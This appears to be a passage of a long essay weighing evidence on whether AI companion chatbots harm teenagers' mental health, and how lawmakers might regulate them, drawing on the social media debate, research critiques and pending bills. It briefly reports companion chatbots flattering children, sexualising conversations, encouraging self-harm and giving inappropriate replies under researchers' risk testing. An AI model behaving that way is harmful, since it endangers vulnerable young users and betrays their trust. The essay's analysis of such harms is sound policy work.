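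According to the notes for an EdTechnical podcast interview, *Is social media really destroying teen mental health?*, Odgers found surprisingly limited AI use among young people and discussed the need for evidence-informed approaches to both social media and AI. The phrase "moral panic" often appears near her name because other people use it when writing about her. Masnick and Beadon's Techdirt page on Odgers includes a July 2026 post in which Masnick uses the phrase in describing her TED talk, but that talk was about social media, and none of the passages he quotes mentions chatbots.

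Her survey is also getting old. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* describes a later Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, which found that more than a quarter used chatbots daily. "Limited use" is therefore no longer a safe description, although the two surveys differ in age groups and questions, so their figures don't measure growth exactly.

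### "Back to square one"

Przybylski and his Oxford colleagues mainly worry that AI researchers will repeat the mistakes of earlier research. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (The Lancet Child and Adolescent Health, 2025), Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues examined 25 prominent reviews of research on technology and young people's mental health and concluded that the field had made several mistakes that AI researchers could easily repeat.

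The first is what Mansfield and colleagues call "mono-causal technological determinism". Researchers plot teenagers' mental health over time, find a technology that arrived at the right moment and treat it as the cause, ignoring everything else that changed. This criticism is plainly aimed at arguments like Haidt's. Mansfield and colleagues also criticise the reliance on self-reported screen time, which people estimate badly. Even an accurate figure would not distinguish an hour of talking to friends from an hour of comparing oneself with strangers. Most of the studies are correlational, although low mood probably leads to more social media use as well as resulting from it. In two of the meta-analyses they examined, either the effects or the disagreement between studies shrank as study quality rose.

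They want AI researchers to specify which use of AI they are studying and which outcome they expect it to affect, to choose designs that can show causation, and to include young people outside rich countries. They also want researchers to collaborate with companies, policymakers, parents and teenagers. The University of Oxford's summary of the paper, *Oxford researchers advocate for comprehensive framework to study AI's impact*, adds that studies should not start by assuming AI is a problem, which is almost exactly the assumption Haidt recommends.

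Yet both camps fear running out of time. Mansfield and colleagues write of "a rapidly closing window", much as Bernstein does, and Przybylski warns that without better research "in ten years we could be back to square one". Bernstein would use the time to regulate, while Mansfield and Przybylski would build the evidence that regulation needs. The weakness of their plan is that children will use companions while the studies run.

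Both Haidt and his sceptics have called for better data. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, Haidt, Hancock and Lim (December 2026) called for independent measurement of harms on each social media platform. Jeff Hancock, whom Odgers cites against Haidt, still disagrees with Haidt about how much social media contributed to the teen mental health crisis.

### Do companions harm young people's mental health?

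So far, research on companions has run into the problem that Mansfield and colleagues describe. In the Hungarian article *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben*, Horváth (2026) describes a Canadian study of nearly 40,000 pupils. More than a fifth had sought emotional support or advice from AI, and these pupils were twice as likely as the others to have emotional difficulties at a clinical level. Adjusting for loneliness and other background factors shrank the gap but did not remove it.

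Chatbots may have made these pupils worse, but the causation could easily run the other way. The researchers themselves suspect that children who are already struggling turn to chatbots, which seems likely, because people seek emotional support when they feel bad. Likewise, clinical difficulties are more common among people who see therapists. Young people interviewed for ASCD's *Bots for Belonging* said that the peers most enthusiastic about chatbots had the fewest friends and the least support. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, found that chatbots with a friend-like style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Neither finding rules out harm. A lonely teenager might turn to a chatbot and then become lonelier, but a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two steps.

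Haidt's essay relies on a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which linked using chatbots for companionship to lower wellbeing. The link was concentrated among people who had small offline social networks, used the chatbot intensively or disclosed a lot to it. This might mean that companions harm isolated people most, or that isolated people who are already unhappy use them most intensively. After Babel accurately calls the result an association and the research "very sparse".

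OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published stronger research in 2025. According to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, one study analysed more than 4 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users, and a second recruited 981 people. The second, a four-week trial with adults, randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how long to use it. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier at the end.

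Bernstein cites this research as showing that heavy, long-term use "increases loneliness". The trial cannot show that, because the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, and participants may have talked to the chatbot more because they were lonely. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can show whether voice and text chatbots affect people differently, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

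The evidence of benefit is no better. Bernstein's brief cites a study of students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent of whom reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have recovered without the app. After Babel says that studies that find chatbots reduce loneliness usually compare them with watching YouTube or being alone, not with human company. This criticism is fair if the chatbot is replacing time with friends, but for an isolated teenager, being alone may be the realistic alternative.

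None of these studies randomly assigned minors to use a companion or go without one. The social media trials have much the same gap. The evidence on whether ordinary use of companions harms teenagers' mental health is weaker than the evidence on social media.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chatbots leave a written record of what they told a particular user. With social media, a family may know that a teenager scrolled for five hours but not what she saw or how it affected her. A chat log can show that a product flattered a child, sexualised the conversation or discouraged him from confiding in his brother. Researchers can also test the chatbots themselves. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a risk assessment in which researchers easily drew inappropriate dialogue about sex, self-harm and violence from AI companions.

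This helps those who warn about companions, at least on product safety, because they can object to a chatbot that encourages self-harm without showing a correlation. It does not help them show that companions worsen mental health in general. A log from one tragedy doesn't show how often such conversations happen, and neither do tests designed to provoke bad replies. Mansfield and colleagues found that social media research lacked records of what people did and relied on people's guesses about their screen time. Logs would also provide such records for companions, but the companies hold most of them.

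Companions also lack much of the collective trap, because a girl who stops using a chatbot does not lose touch with her classmates. Overall, this difference helps the sceptics. Parents can act on Haidt's advice without waiting for other families, which weakens one argument for a ban covering everyone. Trials are also more informative, because Haidt could not so easily object that the participants' friends were still online.

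Some group effects remain. If enough teenagers spend their evenings with chatbots, their classmates will have fewer people to meet. Quitting may also be painful for a user who regards the chatbot as a friend. And a family can act alone only if it knows what the child is doing. Bernstein points out that social media involves other people, while a child can talk to a chatbot in private. In an American survey that Horváth describes, about a fifth of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and almost two-thirds of those had told nobody. This supports Bernstein's view that parental controls are not enough.

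It is also hard to say who uses a companion, because teenagers can confide in ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI. They may ask the same chatbot about algebra and then about a quarrel with a friend. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, found in spring 2025 that 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Pew's later survey found that 64 percent had used any chatbot. The first figure should be smaller, since companions are a kind of chatbot. Common Sense researcher Michael Robb told Education Week (2025) that even if confusion had inflated the numbers somewhat, many children were probably still using companions.

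Asking teenagers why they use AI works better. About 60 percent of American teenagers had tried conversational AI, and 60 percent of those cited friendship as a reason, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. That is roughly 36 percent of all teenagers, half the 72 percent that Common Sense Media reported.

This uncertainty helps sceptics who question alarming statistics, but it can mislead in either direction. A study that lumps homework help with romantic role play could hide serious harm from the role play. Haidt and Rausch accuse social media researchers of this kind of blending.

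AI models change faster than researchers can finish studying them. The OpenAI and MIT trial tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Companies also change their safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would stop its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers, and OpenAI announced alerts for parents of children in acute distress. A chat log from 2024 is therefore poor evidence of what a teenager would encounter in 2026, which helps the companies and their defenders.

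On balance, though, the speed of change helps Haidt more, because a society that waits for firm evidence of harm may always be judging a product that no longer exists. But it also makes his rule harder to apply. If chatbots are "harmful until demonstrated to be safe", a company that showed one model was safe would have to do so again for the next.

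## What the dispute implies for regulating AI companions

Haidt and his critics disagree about what the evidence shows and about how much evidence lawmakers need. These two disagreements are easy to confuse because people who oppose a ban usually also say the research is weak. A simple calculation helps separate the two.

### How sure do lawmakers need to be?

Suppose lawmakers don't know whether a product harms teenagers. If it does, restricting it averts some harm, H. If it doesn't, restricting it forfeits some benefit, B, such as advice or company that teenagers would have got from it. If p is the probability that the product is harmful, the restriction averts harm worth pH on average and forfeits benefit worth (1 − p)B. It pays when the first amount is larger, which means when:

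p > B / (B + H)

Suppose the harm a restriction would prevent if an AI companion is harmful is four times the benefit it would take away if the product is harmless. Restricting the product then makes sense if the chance that it is harmful is above 20 percent, so a regulator could justify the rule even while thinking the product is probably harmless. If the rule prevents only half the harm but loses the same benefit, perhaps because many teenagers evade it, the threshold rises to 33 percent.

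Two people might read the same studies, both put the chance of harm at 30 percent, and still disagree about banning AI companions because one expects a ban to work and the other expects widespread evasion. Another study of whether AI companions are harmful may not resolve their disagreement.

Haidt and Rausch's civil-trial standard amounts to a threshold of 50 percent, which is right only if a mistaken restriction does as much harm as failing to restrict a harmful product. But they also argue that a mistaken restriction does little harm. If so, they are asking for more evidence than they need. Odgers thinks bans do more harm, because they cut some teenagers off from support and draw money away from counsellors. If a mistaken ban did twice as much harm as failing to restrict a harmful product, she would need to be 67 percent sure that the product was harmful before supporting a ban.

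Lawmakers can also choose something narrower than a ban. Suppose H is again four times B, and a rule about how chatbots respond to suicidal users averts half the harm while forfeiting a tenth of the benefit. That rule is better than no rule once the chance of harm passes about 5 percent, and a fully effective ban is better than the rule only above about 31 percent. At 25 percent, the ban would be better than nothing but worse than the rule. These numbers are invented, and a real companion may help some teenagers while harming others, but the comparison shows why someone can take the risk seriously and still oppose a ban.

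### Three approaches

Haidt would presume that companions are harmful until someone shows that they are safe. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) develops a similar idea by comparing companions with medicines. American regulators require testing before a company can sell a new drug or medical device, which takes about nine years for drugs and seven for devices, and they can withdraw the product later. On this model, lawmakers could bar minors from using companions and have addictive features removed. The model is attractive because the company, which has the money and the data, would have to produce the evidence.

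However, a drug stays the same during its trials, while developers often replace a chatbot within months, so nine years of testing would amount to a permanent ban. It is also unclear which products the presumption would cover. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), concludes that policymakers cannot usefully separate "AI companions" from general chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. A presumption of harm might therefore cover the chatbot a teenager uses for algebra, which would make B much larger. *‘No One Paid Me to Disagree With Jonathan Haidt’* (Heer, 2026) quotes the cultural anthropologist Mizuko Ito, who says that the emphasis on social media bans has held back work on privacy and better platform design.

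Odgers and Przybylski want stronger causal evidence before officials act on claims of widespread harm. Odgers would fund services for young people and reform the platforms rather than ban teenagers from them. Ambrose applies similar reasoning to chatbots, recommending transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose also worries that inconsistent state laws will be hard to comply with and will protect few children.

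Requiring causal evidence is a problem because companies may replace a chatbot before anyone has finished testing it. Targeted safeguards can also be too weak. Arturo Béjar, who worked on safety at Meta, testified in August 2026 that some of Instagram's protections were "designed to fail" because users had to switch them on. According to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, he compared this to having to turn on the air bag every time you get into a car. His objection is to optional safeguards, though, and lawmakers could address it by requiring companies to turn them on by default.

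Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, a researcher at Cornell University, proposed a third approach in Science in 2025. They describe a cycle in which companies leave safety research to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives late or never, and governments struggle to regulate without it. According to the University of Cambridge, Matias said that some executives had allegedly refused to fund safety work until there was causal evidence, and had also declined to pay for the research needed to produce it.

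Orben and Matias would replace this cycle with "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, members of the public or affected communities would decide how much evidence of harm justifies testing a remedy. Researchers would then test remedies while still investigating the harm. If a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety testing, panels would require less evidence. The public could also report harms to a registry, as drivers report crashes.

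Under the earlier calculation, a low threshold for a test is easy to defend. A trial of a new safeguard gives up little because it affects few people for a limited time, and it also produces information. The part about secrecy is more debatable, because a company's refusal to share data does not make its product dangerous, although a company with reassuring results would have good reason to publish them. The better argument is that under the present system a company can benefit from keeping everyone ignorant. Registries have a different weakness, because a thousand reports of harm mean little unless researchers also know how many people used the product without trouble.

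Orben and Matias lower the threshold of evidence for testing a remedy, but not for imposing a permanent national ban. A legislator who cites them in support of a ban would need to explain how to evaluate it and what result would lead to its repeal.

### What governments and courts did about social media

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. Less than a year later, we can learn from it whether platforms can keep children out, but it is too early to judge its effect on mental health. Haidt himself allows two years for an improvement, and that is in a community that adopts all four of his norms.

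The British government also acted before it had causal evidence, announcing its under-16 ban on 15 June 2026 while researchers were still interviewing families for a pilot study it had commissioned. DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the report on that study, acknowledges that nobody has established a definitive causal link between social media and harm to young people.

The research firm Savanta interviewed 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17, along with their parents, before and after a month of restrictions in May. One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another lost access from 9pm to 7am, and a third removed the apps. A control group changed nothing. Teenagers in all three restricted groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration. Those who removed the apps also reported losing the most contact with friends, and many thought the rule was too extreme to keep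 up. The curfew was the easiest to enforce, and many families chose to continue it, but some teenagers scrolled earlier or later instead.

EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* wrongly describes the results as evidence of "measurable health benefits under controlled conditions". The study relied on what families said, Savanta considered their preferences when assigning groups, and some participants switched to a rule they found easier. The trial month also included a school holiday with good weather. In its report, DSIT warns against drawing causal conclusions.

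The pilots are more useful as evidence of the practical problems with a ban. Teenagers got round the rules by using old phones and laptops and by persuading their parents to make exceptions. The easier a ban is to evade, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. But the loneliness they described may be worse than a national ban would cause, because their friends were still online. They were also more willing to accept restrictions that applied to everyone, which fits Haidt's argument that teenagers are trapped on social media because their peers use it. That argument is weaker as a reason to ban AI companions, because a teenager's use of a companion depends much less on whether their peers use one.

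The government has since proposed a midnight-to-6am curfew that 16- and 17-year-olds could opt out of. The pilots give some support to a curfew, but not to this one, which is optional and starts three hours later than the one they tested.

American courts have dealt with narrower questions. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a child safety case brought by the state. A Los Angeles jury then found against Meta and YouTube in the case of a young woman who said their products had addicted her. Juries in such cases decide whether a company broke the law or injured a particular person. Neither verdict establishes what caused the historical trends in teen mental health or the size of the average effect on teenagers.

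The largest case ended without a verdict. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent. Meta denied the allegations. The trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026, but about a week later Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. That was about 8 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

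Under the proposed settlement, Meta would put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and limit features such as "like" counts. These measures would change the product rather than ban teenagers from it, and Odgers has called for platform reform too. The settlement shows that governments can obtain remedies without resolving the scientific dispute. It came five years after The Wall Street Journal published Meta's internal research on teenagers, so a child who was 12 then was about 17 when Meta agreed to the changes.

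### Meta's notes on Haidt

Lawsuits can also reveal information that companies would rather keep private. In October 2026, a court filing disclosed internal notes in which Meta set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026) dates the discussions, which included a "whisper strategy", to 2023, the year before *The Anxious Generation* came out.

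In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor lists other plans. Meta's researchers complained that lawyers were blocking studies of young people's mental health, and asked whether the lawyers would approve one that covered only positive outcomes. Meta also hoped to "greatly shape the nature of the questions" in a National Academies assessment of social media.

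That last plan matters because the National Academies' conclusion is among the sceptics' most authoritative evidence. It differed from the Surgeon General's partly because the two bodies asked different questions. O'Connor's list shows what Meta wanted but doesn't show that Meta succeeded. The National Academies might have chosen the same questions without Meta's help, but readers now have a reason to ask how it chose them.

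Suspicion quickly spread to Haidt's critics. After The Times of London linked Odgers to the notes, she replied on 29 October in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (Odgers, 2026). She wrote that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape what she says publicly about teenagers and social media. She stood by her review, cited the National Academies in support, and added that she was not denying that online harms exist. Her denial concerns Meta, and she had separately declared a seat on a YouTube advisory committee.

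Nothing in the notes appears to contradict her. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to Odgers in them. One executive hoped to get "Gellman" to write a takedown. This presumably meant the statistician Andrew Gelman, who says nobody at the company ever contacted him about Haidt. The technology researcher danah boyd (2026) wrote in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* that many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of the plan.

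A company can distort a field even if every critic is sincere. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund or promote honest researchers whose views already suit them, without interfering in their work. Companies also benefit from sound research into other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on the real link between inactivity and obesity. Odgers's emphasis on guns, overdoses and poverty would suit Meta in the same way, whether or not Meta had anything to do with it.

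But this does not make Odgers wrong. Whether parental deaths have risen, or whether experiments on restricting social media have left out young teenagers, depends on the data and not on who benefits from the answer. Haidt has a book and a campaign to defend, and that does not make him wrong either. Readers found the problems in Ferguson's meta-analysis by checking the studies he had included, and knowing his motives would not have revealed them.

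The motives of companies and their critics matter more when outsiders cannot check the data. Meta shelved its Project Mercury experiment without publishing the results, and AI companies now hold most of the chat logs that could show how companions respond to teenagers. If independent researchers had access to those logs, with protections for users' privacy, the public would not need to trust the companies or their critics as much.

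### Laws on AI companions and minors

By the end of July 2026, American states had considered almost 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 states had passed laws, according to JCOTS. Ten of the successful bills included provisions for minors. JCOTS found that several states focused on minors partly because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

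The strictest measures would ban companions for everyone under 18. New York's legislature passed one, S 9051, in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), but the bill still needed the governor's signature. The federal GUARD Act would impose the same ban nationally. Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the act would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, and it joined the Senate calendar on 11 May, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2025).

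California chose narrower rules. Its SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Operators must also regularly remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human, and take steps to prevent it from showing them sexually explicit content. Australia also regulates what companions do, through industry codes that require them to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm.

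Two newer federal bills resemble California's approach. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes the other.

| Measure | Latest step | Main rule for minors | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force January 2026 | Suicide procedures, reminders, limits on sexual content | Targeted safeguards |
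| New York S 9051 | Passed legislature June 2026 | No companion chatbots under 18 | Presumption of harm |
| GUARD Act | Senate calendar May 2026 | No AI companions under 18 | Presumption of harm |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Introduced June 2026 | Duties on safety, privacy and parental controls | Targeted safeguards |
| Kim–Husted bill | Introduced July 2026 | Parental safeguards; no romantic interactions or encouragement of self-harm | Targeted safeguards |

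Haidt would presume harm until a company demonstrates safety. Flat bans on AI companions for minors are in one respect stricter, because they give companies little reason to try to demonstrate it.

Congress has not settled on an approach to children's online safety. The House passed a legislative package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and chatbots, and that several senators called the House version "toothless".

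Social media comes up often in debates about regulating AI companions. Senator Chris Coons, supporting action on chatbots, said that AI was developing even faster and that "we have even less time" to rein it in. PYMNTS attributes some of the urgency to criticism that lawmakers failed to act forcefully on social media.

JCOTS uses the social media precedent most carefully. It concedes there is little evidence that chatbot design causes harm across the population, but recommends legislation anyway, drawing three lessons from social media: voluntary commitments mostly failed, science alone could not provide timely solutions, and a lack of public data delayed action. These lessons hold even if Haidt is wrong about the rise in teenage mental illness. The Brookings case for treating companions like medicines is more vulnerable if he is wrong, because it relies on the claim that screens and social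 media have already damaged children's mental health.

JCOTS would have Virginia regulate design features, require companies to disclose information and review the law's effects after passing it. This is similar to Orben and Matias's approach, but they would test remedies before or alongside legislation. A statewide law with no comparison group is a poor test of a remedy.

Companies may challenge such laws in court. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told Medill (2026), Northwestern University's journalism school, that he expected AI companies to copy the free-speech defence that had worked for social media companies, but he thought it would be weaker for chatbots. The judge's early ruling in the Garcia case supports his view, but the case settled before a higher court reviewed the ruling.

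Technology companies are also trying to influence the legal definitions. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. If a law covers only chatbots that companies market as companions, it doesn't protect a 14-year-old who confides in a general-purpose chatbot.
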